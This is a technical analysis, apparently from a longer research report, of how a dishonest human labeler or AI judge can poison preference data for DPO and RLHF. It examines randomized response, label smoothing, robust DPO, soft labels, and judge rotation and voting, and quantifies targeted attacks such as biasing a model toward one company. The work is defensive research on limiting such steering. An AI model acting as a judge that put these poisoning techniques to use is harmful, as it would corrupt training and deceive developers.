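The same thing can happen with preference labels. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels, coded +1 if the labeler preferred the response recommending a certain company and −1 otherwise, and training depends only on their mean. (This is exact for the first DPO step if all the pairs have the same gradient difference v, and a simplification otherwise.) One labeler answers +1 on 500 comparisons where their honest answer would be −1. Without randomization, this raises the mean by 2 × 500/10,000, or 0.10.

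If the developer applies randomized response at ε = 1 after receiving the labels, the flips leave each label with 0.462 of its value on average (0.731 − 0.269). The labeler's 500 reversals now move the mean by only 0.046, but the honest signal shrinks by the same factor. Honest labels that would have given a mean of 0.30 now give 0.139, so the attack is as large relative to the honest signal as it was before.

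If the developer debiases, dividing the mean by 0.462, the honest signal returns to full size and the labeler's shift returns to 0.10.

Third, labelers may flip their own labels before sending them, as in Warner's survey. An honest labeler with 500 answers of −1 would send about 366 labels of −1 and 134 of +1. A dishonest labeler ignores the coin and sends 500 labels of +1. This changes 366 messages, which moves the raw mean by 0.073 and the debiased mean by 0.158. The labeler therefore has more influence than in a dataset with no privacy protection. Leaving out the debiasing doesn't remove this advantage, because honest labels would then count at 46% of their value and dishonest ones at full value.

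The table shows the same calculation for other values of ε. The last column gives the standard deviation that the random flips add to the debiased mean when the developer does the flipping.

| ε | Developer flips, no debiasing | Developer flips and debiases | Labeler controls the coin, developer debiases | Noise in the debiased mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.096 | 0.10 | 0.102 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.10 | 0.158 | 0.019 |
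| 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.10 | 0.254 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.200 |

At ε = 0.1, a labeler who controls the coin and 5% of the labels can move the mean by 1.05, more than half of the range from −1 to +1. Stronger privacy makes this attack more powerful, because the developer has to scale up every message more to recover the honest signal.

When the developer flips the labels, randomized response can hide an individual label, as the noise column shows. At ε = 1, reversing one label moves the debiased mean by 0.0002, about a hundredth of the noise, so nobody who sees the result could tell which way that label went. Reversing 500 labels moves the mean by 0.10, about five times the noise. At ε = 0.1, the noise would hide even that shift, but it would also hide any honest signal of the same size.

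Randomized response therefore hides which label someone gave, but it does not reduce one labeler's average influence relative to everyone else's. PrivDPO, which debiases by design, has the same property.

A labeler with a narrow aim gains or loses just as little from the flips. In the earlier example, a labeler reverses 40 of the 200 pairs that bear on one company's reputation. If every honest label would be −1, the reversals move the mean from −1 to −0.6. After the developer's flips at ε = 1, they move it from −0.462 to −0.277, which still removes 40% of the signal. To turn the average label in the company's favor, the labeler must reverse more than 100 of the 200 pairs, with or without the flips. Random noise can help the labeler in some runs, since the mean of 200 scrambled labels has a standard deviation of about 0.06, but it is equally likely to work against the labeler.

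The formal guarantee also fails if the labeler controls the coin. The e^(Kε) limit covers only what a labeler feeds into the randomizer. A labeler who bypasses the randomizer can cut the probability of a scrambled label of −1 from 73.1% to zero. No finite ε allows this, so the lower bound on the attacker's cost no longer holds.

### Why other local protocols have the same weakness

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that no non-interactive local protocol can keep labels private without giving cheaters extra weight. In such a protocol, each person scrambles their own data and sends one message, with no follow-up questions. If the protocol is ε-private and estimates a mean, cheaters can move the result roughly 1/ε times as far as they could by only lying about their data.

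Suppose honest opinion is evenly split, and the attacker takes over 500 of 10,000 labelers at random and makes them all send +1 without the random flips. The developer should then receive about 5,250 messages of +1, 500 from the attacker and 4,750 from the other labelers. An honest population with a true mean of 0.108 would also produce about 5,250, because random flips at ε = 1 shrink 0.108 to 0.05, so no analysis of the messages can reliably distinguish the two cases. An estimator that gets the honest case right must be wrong by about 0.108 under attack. If the same 500 labelers had only lied and let the flips proceed, the error would have been about 0.05.

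(The shift here is 0.108 and not 0.158 because the 500 labelers' honest answers would have been evenly split. In the earlier example they would all have been −1, which gives the attacker more to reverse.)

Cheu and colleagues extend this argument from randomized response to other ε-private protocols using an older result. For binary data, one can reproduce the output of any ε-private randomizer by applying randomized response and then processing the answer without looking at the original data. An attacker can therefore choose the message they would have sent under randomized response, apply that processing, and send the result. Any attack that succeeds against randomized response works equally well against these protocols.

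The exact theorem is weaker than the sketch. It applies when there are at least 931 participants and the attacker controls at most an eighth of them. Under those conditions, the protocol has at least a 1/78 probability of making a large error, about 0.075 with the numbers above, either on honest data or under attack. That probability is small, but the theorem is meant to show how the error must grow as ε shrinks. The explicit attack on randomized response succeeds on average, rather than once in 78 attempts.

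Cheu and colleagues also show that the problem gets worse when people choose among many options. If each person picks one of d items and the developer estimates how often people pick each one, attackers can distort the estimated distribution about √d/ε times as much as they could by lying. If a developer asks labelers to pick the best of 100 responses, √d is 10. The simplest extension of randomized response, with one scrambled bit per item, is about √d times easier to manipulate than the best protocol, even though some of the weaker protocols are just as accurate when everyone is honest.

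A developer who gets 500 labels from one person can check whether that person is randomizing them, which the theorem does not take into account. At ε = 1, an honest labeler's randomized answers should be wrong at least 27% of the time on comparisons with an obvious right answer, so someone who never flips a label would be right too often. A careful attacker can evade this check by randomizing the ordinary comparisons and answering without randomization only on the few that matter.

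### Corruption before and after the flips

Researchers who study preference training have found the same difference in their bounds on the trained policy's quality. They distinguish corruption before privatization, where someone changes the labels before the random flips, from corruption after privatization, where someone changes them afterwards. The first case covers an untrusted labeler whose answers the developer randomly flips, and the second covers a labeler who controls the random flips or an intruder who edits the stored dataset.

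The results use the factor

c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which is 2.16 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1. It is the number by which debiasing multiplies a scrambled label.

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) analyzes RLHF with linear reward models and DPO with log-linear policies. The attacker can inspect the whole dataset before choosing which K labels to change. At ε = 1, the training loss replaces a randomized label of 1 with 1.58 and a randomized label of 0 with −0.58, so that the effect of the random flips cancels on average. Changing a label from 0 to 1 before the flips therefore raises its average value by 1, whereas changing it after the flips raises its value by 2.16, from −0.58 to 1.58.

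*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to general classes of policies, including neural networks. It replaces DPO's logarithmic loss, which a single bad label can make arbitrarily large, with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. It also adds a second penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which reduces the data coverage the proof needs. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) proves a better bound for the same algorithm.

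All three papers bound the gap in average true reward between the trained policy and a good comparison policy. The table gives the part of each bound that comes from corruption, with its value for K/N = 0.05 and ε = 1. The table leaves out other factors, some of them large.

| Analysis | Corruption before the flips | Corruption after the flips |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Wu and Orabona, linear models | √(K/N) = 0.22 | c(ε)·√(K/N) = 0.48 |
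| The same, with data covering every direction | K/N = 0.05 | c(ε)·K/N = 0.11 |
| *Square χPO*, general policies | √(K/N) = 0.22 | √(c(ε)·K/N) = 0.33 |
| Weng and colleagues, general policies | K/N = 0.05 | c(ε)·K/N = 0.11 |

The bounds also include an error from limited data. Random flips multiply this error by c(ε) in both orders, so a developer needs about 4.7 times as many labels for the same accuracy at ε = 1, and about 400 times as many at ε = 0.1. More data reduces this error toward zero but leaves the error from corruption unchanged as long as the attacker's share stays the same.

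The improvement from √(K/N) to K/N depends on the attacker being unable to concentrate the damage on chosen pairs. *Square χPO* and Weng and colleagues both assume Huber corruption, in which every label independently has the same small chance of coming from a bad source. If that chance is 5%, the average label for any given pair can move by at most 0.10 on the scale from −1 to +1, so the mean squared error is at most 0.01 and its root is at most 0.10. An attacker who can pick the pairs could instead reverse 5% of them, causing an error of 2 on those pairs and none on the rest, for a mean squared error of 0.20 and a root of 0.45. The older analysis of *Square χPO* gave an error bound that fits the second case, even though its assumptions allowed only the first. Weng and colleagues corrected this, and they show that the new dependence on K/N and ε matches known lower limits, apart from a factor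 for data coverage.

Huber corruption describes an untrusted labeler fairly well if the developer assigns comparisons at random, because each pair then has the same chance of reaching that labeler, who may answer it in any way. It fits poorly when labelers choose their own tasks, because a labeler with a particular goal would choose the comparisons relevant to it. Weng and colleagues leave open whether their bound for general policies extends to attackers who adapt to the whole dataset. Their results do cover online training, in which the developer repeatedly samples new responses and collects new labels. In that setting, the corruption in one round may depend on everything that happened in earlier rounds.

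### What the reward bounds leave unprotected

These bounds limit steering less tightly than they appear to, because for general policies the small numbers omit a factor that includes e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 2, e^(2R) is about 55, so 5% corruption gives a bound of about 2.7, which exceeds the largest gap that could occur. With R = 5, the bound becomes uninformative when about two or three labels in 10,000 are corrupted. These thresholds are only indicative, because the bound also has an unstated constant. A reward of 5 is not extreme, since under the Bradley–Terry model a lead of 5 means winning 99.3% of comparisons. The theorems are therefore more useful for showing how damage grows with K/N and ε than for certifying any particular model.

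They also concern average reward, which may barely change under a narrow attack. If questions about one company are 2% of all prompts, losing one unit of reward on each lowers the average by only 0.02.

The proofs also assume that the class of policies contains the best policy for the training objective, or one close to it, and that the reference policy produces the kinds of responses the comparison policy favors often enough for the labels to cover them. Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model, although *Square χPO* includes a version without that assumption, which uses a different measure of success.

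Zhou, Wu and Orabona tested whether it matters for a neural network if labels are corrupted before or after the random flips. They trained GPT2-large, a small language model from 2019, on a synthetic dataset of 1,697 financial questions, each with a cautious and a risky answer, and corrupted 10% of the labels. A larger model compared each trained model's answers with those it gave before preference training. At ε = 1, the trained model won 69.6% of comparisons when corruption came before the flips and 65.4% when it came after. At ε = 0.5, the figures were 64.4% and 58.6%.

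The direction agrees with the theory, but the first difference is smaller than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about five points. Corruption after the flips also left more labels wrong than corruption before them, 34% against 32% at ε = 1 and 44% against 40% at ε = 0.5, which may explain much of the gap. The experiment chose the corrupted labels at random, so it doesn't show what a labeler who chooses the pairs could do.

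### Whether avoiding debiasing would help

Debiasing restores a dishonest labeler's influence, so a developer might look for a training loss that works without debiasing. Weng and colleagues show that the ordinary logarithmic loss achieves a nearly optimal error rate under random flips, which earlier work had doubted. With this loss, the developer adjusts the prediction rather than the label. If the policy implies a 90% chance that response A wins, then at ε = 1 the scrambled label favors A with probability 0.462 × 0.90 + 0.269, or 68%, and training compares that probability with the scrambled label.

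In a test at ε = 0.5 on the financial questions, models trained with this loss, the debiased loss and the squared loss each won about 64% to 66% of comparisons against the model from before preference training. The new loss is simpler to code, but it doesn't limit an untrusted labeler either. It fits best when the adjusted prediction equals the share observed in the scrambled labels. At ε = 1, recovering the original probability then means subtracting 0.269 and dividing by 0.462, which is Warner's formula again. With enough data, a dishonest label therefore has the same average effect as under debiasing.

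A developer who ignores the flips ends up with weaker preferences from honest and dishonest labelers alike, because the random flips then act, on average, like label smoothing.

### Keeping the coin away from the labeler

The easiest way to enforce honest randomization is for the developer to collect the true answers and randomly flip some of them. The developer then sees what each person said, which gives up one benefit of Warner's method, but that loss is unimportant to someone who uses randomized response only to limit an untrusted labeler. With an AI judge, there is usually no reason to do anything else. A developer who instead prompts the judge to give the wrong answer 27% of the time is relying on the judge to randomize honestly. The developer must also keep the random seed secret, because a labeler who can predict the flips can cancel them.

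Human labelers may also want protection from the developer, in which case someone else has to guarantee the flips. Ambainis and colleagues designed cryptographic protocols for this. In one of them, the respondent prepares a list of encrypted answers, with fixed proportions of true and false ones, and proves that the proportions are right without revealing which answers are which. The interviewer then chooses one item to open through oblivious transfer, which hides the choice from the respondent and the other items from the interviewer. With 19 true answers and 7 false ones, the chance of opening a true answer is 73.1%, which matches ε = 1.

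The respondent must not learn the outcome early, because a respondent who saw that the interviewer was about to receive the "wrong" answer could repeatedly break off the exchange to filter out unwelcome flips. Ambainis and colleagues offer a more efficient version without this protection and suggest switching to the stronger one if too many respondents quit halfway.

Cheu and colleagues mention three other remedies. Software attestation lets a device prove that it is running the approved labeling program, including its random flips. Multiparty computation lets several servers jointly add up the labels and apply noise without any server seeing an individual answer. Shuffling mixes everyone's messages before the developer sees them. This mixing provides some of the privacy, so each person can add less noise and the developer needs to magnify the messages less. But the developer then no longer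 knows which labels came from whom, and so can't check any one labeler's record.

*Square χPO* also has a version for central privacy, which adds randomness only when choosing the final policy. The labeler then has no randomized labels to tamper with, and the errors from privacy and corruption add up. But the algorithm has to sample from the entire class of policies, which is infeasible for a language model, and the paper presents it as a theoretical benchmark.

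Even perfect enforcement only takes the labeler from the third setting back to the second. In the example at ε = 1, it reduces the shift from 0.158 to 0.10, the same as with no privacy. Ambainis and colleagues promise only this same limit for their polls, where a cheater can still lie but counts for exactly one vote.

### How many bits a scrambled label carries

Randomized response does strictly limit one thing, the amount of information that each label conveys about the labeler's choice. In information theory, a device that flips each bit with a fixed probability f is called a binary symmetric channel. The most information it can carry per bit sent is

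1 − H(f), where H(f) = −f·log₂ f − (1 − f)·log₂(1 − f).

H(f) measures the uncertainty that the flips introduce. At ε = 1, f is 0.269 and H(f) is 0.84, so a scrambled label carries at most 0.16 bits, compared with 1 bit for an unscrambled one. The limit is 0.87 bits at ε = 4 and 0.0018 at ε = 0.1.

No other ε-private way of scrambling a binary label can preserve more information about it than randomized response. Any such method's output could be produced by processing the output of randomized response, as in the proof by Cheu and colleagues, and processing cannot add information about the original label. This limit assumes that the labeler doesn't control the coin, since a labeler who does can send a full bit each time.

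At 0.16 bits per label, 1,000 labels can carry up to 160 bits, enough for 20 characters of text. Reaching that limit would take an elaborate code and a receiver designed to decode it, which gradient descent is not. But a labeler who wants to steer a model rarely needs to send that much. It takes only one bit to specify which of two companies the model should favor, and the labeler can send that bit repeatedly by favoring the same company in every relevant comparison.

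With 25 such comparisons at ε = 1, the majority of the scrambled labels matches the labeler's choice 99.3% of the time. With 101, the majority differs from that choice less than once in a million times. The random flips that make a single answer deniable barely affect the majority when the labeler gives the same answer a hundred times.

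## What label smoothing limits and what it leaves open

In label smoothing, the developer leaves every label unchanged but trains on it as if it were slightly uncertain. This has the same average effect as flipping labels at random without correcting for the flips, but it involves no randomness. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton studied the technique for classifiers in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019). Eric Mitchell applied it to DPO in a 2023 note, and researchers usually call the result conservative DPO.

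### How smoothing changes the loss

For a smoothing rate α between 0 and 0.5, the loss for one pair is

L_α = −(1 − α) log σ(βq) − α log σ(−βq).

The first part is the ordinary DPO loss, and the second is the loss the pair would have had with the opposite label. With weights 1 − α and α, their sum is the average loss if the developer flipped the label with probability α. An α of 0.1 therefore corresponds to randomized response at ε = 2.2, and an α of 0.269 to ε = 1.

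The formula also has a simpler form. Since log σ(βq) − log σ(−βq) = βq,

L_α = −log σ(βq) + αβq.

So smoothing adds a penalty that rises steadily as the policy favors the chosen response more. The gradients become

honest label: ∇L_α = −β(σ(−βq) − α) v

flipped label: ∇L_α = +β(σ(βq) − α) v,

and they differ by β(1 − 2α)v. At α = 0.1, a flipped label shifts the gradient by 0.8βv, compared with βv in plain DPO.

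Smoothing also gives each pair a stopping point. The honest gradient reaches zero when σ(−βq) = α, which is when the margin βq equals log((1 − α)/α). For α = 0.1 this is 2.2, where the policy implies a 90% chance that the chosen response wins. Plain DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) show in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* that if a share s of the labels on a comparison favors response A, plain DPO fits that comparison best at a margin of log(s/(1 − s)). With a single label, s is 1 and the best margin is infinite.

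### Whether the stopping point is a cap

A margin of 2.2 allows a very large change in the policy. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it corresponds to a q of about 22, so training can multiply the odds of one response over the other by about 3.5 billion. If the reference policy makes an honest answer a million times as probable as a false one, a single false label that training fits completely could make the false answer about 3,500 times as probable as the honest one. Training rarely goes that far on one pair, but the stopping point wouldn't prevent it.

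Smoothing also provides no differential privacy, because it adds no randomness. A target of 0.9 for response A reveals the labeler's choice as clearly as a target of 1, so a smoothed label still carries the full bit of information.

Shrinking each label's push doesn't help much either, because it shrinks the push of honest labels by the same proportion. At the first training step, every gradient points the same way as in plain DPO and is 1 − 2α times as long. Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, divides its updates by the recent size of the gradients, which mostly cancels this reduction.

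The most serious gap is that the stopping point applies to each pair separately, while a labeler can influence many pairs that share a feature. Suppose a log-linear policy is trained on labels from someone who always picks the response that praises a certain company slightly more. In each pair, the difference in praise has length 0.1, and the other differences have length 1 and point in a direction unique to that pair. No other labels affect the policy's weight on praise. With α = 0.1, training to convergence brings every labeled pair to a margin of 2.2. The table shows the margins on two pairs the labeler never saw.

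| Pairs labeled this way | Margin on each labeled pair | New pair with the same difference in praise | New pair with ten times the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 20 |

Training on one label mostly fits the peculiarities of that pair, but training on a hundred labels can fit all of them with a smaller total change by favoring praise for the company, a preference that carries over to new responses. The last column far exceeds 2.2 because the stopping point limits only pairs in the training data.

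Smoothing tightens the formal bound, Δ/μ, that Yang and colleagues place on how far an attack can move the parameters of a log-linear policy. It shrinks Δ, the change in the gradient, by the factor 1 − 2α. More importantly, it can keep the curvature μ from vanishing. The curvature of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is 0.09 at a margin of 2.2 but only 0.00005 at a margin of 10, so the bound is tighter for a policy that stops at a smaller margin. But Δ still grows with the number of labels the attacker flips.

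### The debiased loss of robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that smoothing doesn't recover the loss the developer would have had with correct labels. If random errors reverse a share α of the labels, smoothing weakens the signal further instead of repairing it. Their alternative, robust DPO, subtracts the loss for the opposite label:

L_deb = [(1 − α) · L(label) − α · L(opposite label)] / (1 − 2α).

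To see why this works on average, let L be the loss for the correct label and L′ the loss for the wrong one. The observed label is correct with probability 1 − α and contributes (1 − α)L − αL′. It is wrong with probability α and contributes (1 − α)L′ − αL. The L′ terms cancel in the weighted sum, which leaves ((1 − α)² − α²)L, or (1 − 2α)L. Dividing by 1 − 2α gives L.

Algebraically, robust DPO is label smoothing with a negative rate, −α/(1 − 2α). It increases every label's effect on the gradient by the amount needed to make up for the random flips. A reversed label shifts the gradient by βv/(1 − 2α), which is 1.25βv at α = 0.1 and 5βv at α = 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves further in the wrong direction on a flipped pair than plain DPO does. They rely on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones.

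If the developer randomly flips the labels after collecting them, the debiased loss brings a dishonest label's average push back to βv. If nobody randomizes the labels and the developer uses the debiased loss only as a precaution, a dishonest labeler gets the full increase in push that the loss gives each label.

The table shows the margin at which training would settle under each loss, for one comparison that many labelers have answered. The honest labelers all agree, and an untrusted labeler reverses a share of the labels. Both modified losses use α = 0.1.

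| Share reversed | Plain DPO | Smoothed | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | 2.20 | no limit |
| 1% | 4.60 | 2.11 | no limit |
| 20% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 60% | −0.41 | −0.32 | −0.51 |

Smoothing makes a strong consensus less sensitive to a few reversed labels. Reversing 1% of the labels on a comparison lowers the margin only from 2.20 to 2.11. But the margin changes sign at the same point under all three losses, when the labeler controls half of the labels on that comparison.

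### Why the proof does not cover chosen flips

The theorem behind robust DPO assumes that every label has the same chance α of being flipped, whatever the pair is about, and that the developer knows α. It also assumes bounded parameters. For log-linear policies whose data cover every feature, the bound on lost reward is 1/(1 − 2α) times as large as it would be with no flips. Reaching the same accuracy as with no flips therefore takes about 1.6 times as many labels when 10% are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

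A labeler who chooses which labels to reverse breaks the first assumption. In the earlier example of 40 reversed labels about one company, the flip rate is 0.4% overall but 20% among pairs about that company. With α set to the overall rate of 0.004, the debiased loss is almost identical to the plain DPO loss. Setting α = 0.2 for the pairs about the company would cancel the attack on average, because the labeler received a random fifth of them. To do this, the developer would need to know which topic the labeler targeted and how often the labels were reversed, and an attacker has good reason to hide both.

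Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing α by cross-validation. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, they tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best accuracy on held-out labels with 0.1. Cross-validation could detect widespread random error, but it is much less likely to detect a narrow attack, especially if the same labeler supplied some of the held-out labels.

### Soft labels and margins that vary by pair

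A single smoothing rate treats an obvious comparison and a close one alike. Soft preference labels give each pair its own target, such as a 70% chance that response A is better. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) puts this probability, p, inside the DPO loss:

L = −log σ((2p − 1)βq).

A pair keeps most of its weight at p = 0.95 and a tenth or less at p = 0.55. Reversing a label shifts the gradient by (2p − 1)βv, the same amount as under smoothing with α = 1 − p. Unlike the smoothed loss, this loss has no finite stopping point unless p is 0.5.

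Soft labels can give an untrusted labeler more influence, because whoever supplies p controls how much a label counts as well as which answer it favors. A dishonest labeler can report complete certainty on the pairs that matter, while labels from honest labelers who admit doubt count for less. The paper used the probabilities an AI judge assigned to the two answers as its soft labels, so a hidden preference in the judge could affect both the direction and the weight of a label.

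*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu et al., 2025) subtracts a target γ from the margin, so the loss becomes −log σ(βq − γ). It raises γ for pairs the policy already separates clearly and lowers it for pairs that look close. The paper shows that, for small adjustments, this is approximately label smoothing with a higher rate on the close pairs.

A positive target increases each label's effect at the start of training. With γ = 1, reversing a label shifts the first gradient by 1.46βv, more than in plain DPO. The method also relies on the policy's own margins to distinguish clear pairs from doubtful ones. A labeler who gives enough consistent false labels changes those margins, and the method may then treat the false labels as reliable.

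Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, go further and try to correct labels during training. Their method compares each pair's margin with a running average and estimates how far to treat the label as correct, reversed or a tie. It then trains partly in the opposite direction on pairs that look reversed. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, its reversal score ranked a flipped pair above an unflipped one 73% of the time. They warn that early errors in the policy may reinforce themselves, and they add a warm-up period of ordinary DPO to reduce this risk. The warm-up wouldn't help much against a labeler who controls most of the labels on a narrow topic, because the policy would learn the false preference first and might then treat the honest labels as reversed.

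### What smoothing costs in quality

Smoothing mostly did poorly in early experiments with DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT2-large to write positive movie reviews from 10,000 labeled pairs and randomly flipped 40% of the labels. On a sentiment score from 0 to 1, plain DPO reached 0.88 after 1,000 steps and smoothed DPO reached 0.83. Debiased DPO reached 0.99, the same score as plain DPO trained on clean labels. Smoothing did help when they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.87. Debiasing raised it to 0.94.

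They also trained on Anthropic's dialogues without adding label flips. Plain DPO raised Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 46% compared with the model before preference training. Smoothing at α = 0.1 raised it by 39%, and debiasing at the same α raised it by 51%.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports a larger drop in performance on Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday plans such as how to see a movie. With 10% random flips, plain DPO won 83.0% of comparisons against a larger model's answers, and conservative DPO won 73.4%. Most of this gap was present without the flips, when the figures were 83.2% and 76.0%. Conservative DPO in this experiment used a separate soft label for each pair, and many of those labels gave the preferred answer a probability far below 90%, so the result probably overstates how much a small fixed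 α would lower the win rate.

The paper attributes the loss to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing good text. Conservative DPO stops once its implied preference matches the soft label. This made it the best of the tested methods at predicting the judge's preferences on average. But a policy can match those probabilities while its most likely answer is still mediocre. However, conservative DPO beat plain DPO by about one to two points when the researchers trained one model on data for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict.

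Newer results differ somewhat. Sun and colleagues added a loss they call rDPO to ordinary DPO. This raised the average score on two chat benchmarks from 39.5 to 44.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 40.7 to 42.0 for Llama-3-8B, but lowered it slightly for Gemma-2-9B. Adding rDPO to SimPO, a relative of DPO with no reference policy, gained about one point for Mistral-7B at both 10% and 20% random flips. Their formula for rDPO is the smoothed loss, but the name and citation refer to the debiased one. If the code follows the citation, the gains come from debiasing rather than smoothing.

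Two tests from 2026 are less favorable to label smoothing. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on summaries and dialogues with 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels flipped at random, and GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers with those of plain DPO. In all six settings, smoothed DPO lost more often than it won, while debiased DPO won more often than it lost. On summaries with 20% flips, smoothing won 14% of comparisons, lost 36% and tied the rest, while debiasing won 45% and lost 13%. Cho and colleagues tested three models on seven benchmarks without adding any flips. Conservative DPO's win rate against plain DPO was below 50% in 18 of the 21 cases, and in most of those it was between 40% and 50%.

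Smoothing might look better with a different β. At the same β, its stopping point keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, so part of the lost quality may come from learning less. A smaller β would let the policy move further, but false labels would also move it further. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise the stopping point for q from about 22 to 44, regardless of who supplied the label.

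## What judge rotation and voting limit

Label smoothing and random flips treat every judge's labels the same way. A developer with several judges can also limit each one's influence by deciding who labels what. Suppose one of k judges is untrusted. The developer can pick one judge at random to label the whole dataset (a single draw), send each comparison to a judge picked at random (rotation), or have all k judges label every comparison and use the majority label (voting). These arrangements limit different things, and only the single draw limits how much one judge can change the probability of an outcome.

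### A single draw compared with rotation

Under a single draw, the probability of any outcome S is the average of its probabilities under the k judges:

P(S) = (P₁(S) + … + P_k(S))/k.

The untrusted judge controls only one of these terms, which lies between 0 and 1, so the judge can change P(S) by at most 1/k. This gives labeler-level label DP with ε = 0 and δ = 1/k without adding noise to the labels.

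When one of ten judges is drawn for each run, an untrusted judge can raise an outcome's probability from 50% to at most 60%, while labeler-level label DP at ε = 1 would allow a rise to 81.6%. For rare outcomes, the draw protects less than label DP because it allows a rise from 1% to 11%, compared with 2.7% at ε = 1. Nothing restrains the untrusted judge in the one run in ten assigned to it.

The protection also weakens with each draw if the developer draws a new judge for each new model. With ten judges, the chance that the untrusted judge labels at least one of five generations is 41%. A developer who redraws after every disappointing run loses the guarantee altogether, because the untrusted judge's labels may be the ones that make a model look good.

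With k judges, rotation gives each about 1/k of the comparisons. If ten judges share 10,000 comparisons, each gets about 1,000, give or take 30. On average, the untrusted judge shifts the labels exactly as much as it would if the developer drew one judge at random for the whole run, but rotation spreads that shift evenly over all runs. Suppose every honest judge would label the pairs about one company −1, and the untrusted judge labels them +1. The mean label is about −0.8 in every run under rotation, whereas with a single draw it is −1 in nine runs out of ten and +1 in the tenth.

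Rotation therefore works well when the honest judges agree, but much worse when they have no clear preference. Suppose 200 pairs differ in how warmly they mention the company, and each honest judge's choice is a coin toss. With ten honest judges, most of the 200 labels favor the warmer response in 47% of runs (slightly under half because some runs tie). If one of the ten always picks the warmer response, that share rises to 91% under rotation but only to 52% under a single draw. With 2,000 such pairs, the share under rotation is above 99.99%.

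Rotation limits how much an untrusted judge can change the probability of an outcome if very few comparisons matter to the attacker. If T comparisons matter and each is assigned at random to one of k judges, the chance that the untrusted judge gets none of them is (1 − 1/k)^T. The judge can change the outcome only if it gets at least one. With ten judges, it can therefore change the probability by at most 10 percentage points if one comparison matters, 65 if ten do and 99.5 if fifty do.

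All these figures assume that the developer assigns prompts to judges at random. If the developer goes through the judges in a fixed order while the prompts are sorted by topic, or sends medical questions to the one labeler with medical training, a single labeler may supply only 1% of the dataset's labels but every label on a topic.

### What voting adds, and what it costs

Suppose three judges each pick the better response 75% of the time and make their errors independently. All three are right 42.2% of the time and exactly two are right another 42.2%, so a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If one judge instead always picks the worse response, the vote is right only when both of the others are, which happens 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the time. If the judges take equal turns instead of voting, that same judge lowers the share of correct labels from 75% to 50%.

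| Judges | Rotation, all honest | Rotation, one always wrong | Vote, all honest | Vote, one always wrong | Labels per comparison when voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 84% | 56% | 3 |
| 5 | 75% | 60% | 90% | 74% | 5 |
| 9 | 75% | 67% | 95% | 89% | 9 |

When half the labels are wrong, the dataset contains no information on average about which responses are better. With three judges, one saboteur who is always wrong can reduce rotation to this point, while voting keeps a weak signal. But to be wrong every time, the saboteur has to know the right answers. If the saboteur is no better informed than the other judges and reverses their own honest answers, 58% of labels are correct under rotation and 66% under voting.

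Having three judges vote on each comparison triples the labeling cost. With the same budget, the developer could label three times as many comparisons once each. If all the judges are honest and all the comparisons measure the same thing, this gives about 6% more signal relative to the noise than voting does. Voting is therefore worth the extra cost mainly as protection against bad judges, or when new comparisons are hard to get.

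A judge on a panel of three decides a label only when the other two disagree, which happens 37.5% of the time in the example above. It would happen 9.5% of the time if the other two were each right 95% of the time, and 50% of the time if they were guessing. On a panel of nine whose other members are guessing, a judge casts the deciding vote on 27% of comparisons. Under rotation, that judge would decide 11% of them.

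Voting protects clear-cut comparisons better than rotation does, but it is worse at protecting close ones, which an attacker with a hidden preference would use. In the animal-preference experiment of Magistrali and colleagues, for example, the responses were lists of numbers, and an honest judge has little reason to prefer one list to another. With voting, each judge also votes on all N comparisons, so m rises to N in any privacy bound that depends on it.

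A stricter rule keeps a label only if every judge agrees. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that operate a computer through its screen, describes ZeroGUI, which asks a judge several times whether a task succeeded and requires unanimous answers. According to the survey, this greatly reduces the number of failures the judge counts as successes.

Requiring judges to agree unanimously on preference labels would give an untrusted judge a veto. If two judges are each 75% accurate and a third always picks the worse response, the developer would discard 94% of the comparisons, and every remaining label would be wrong. The third judge could do this on one topic and answer honestly on everything else.

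### Judges that make the same mistakes

The gain from 75% to 84% depends on the judges making independent errors. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 75% of the time, and the developer has paid for two extra judges that add no accuracy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much errors overlap in a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

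Kohli recorded where each judge was wrong and computed the average correlation φ between the errors of two judges. A standard formula from survey statistics then gives the number of independent votes that would be worth as much as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

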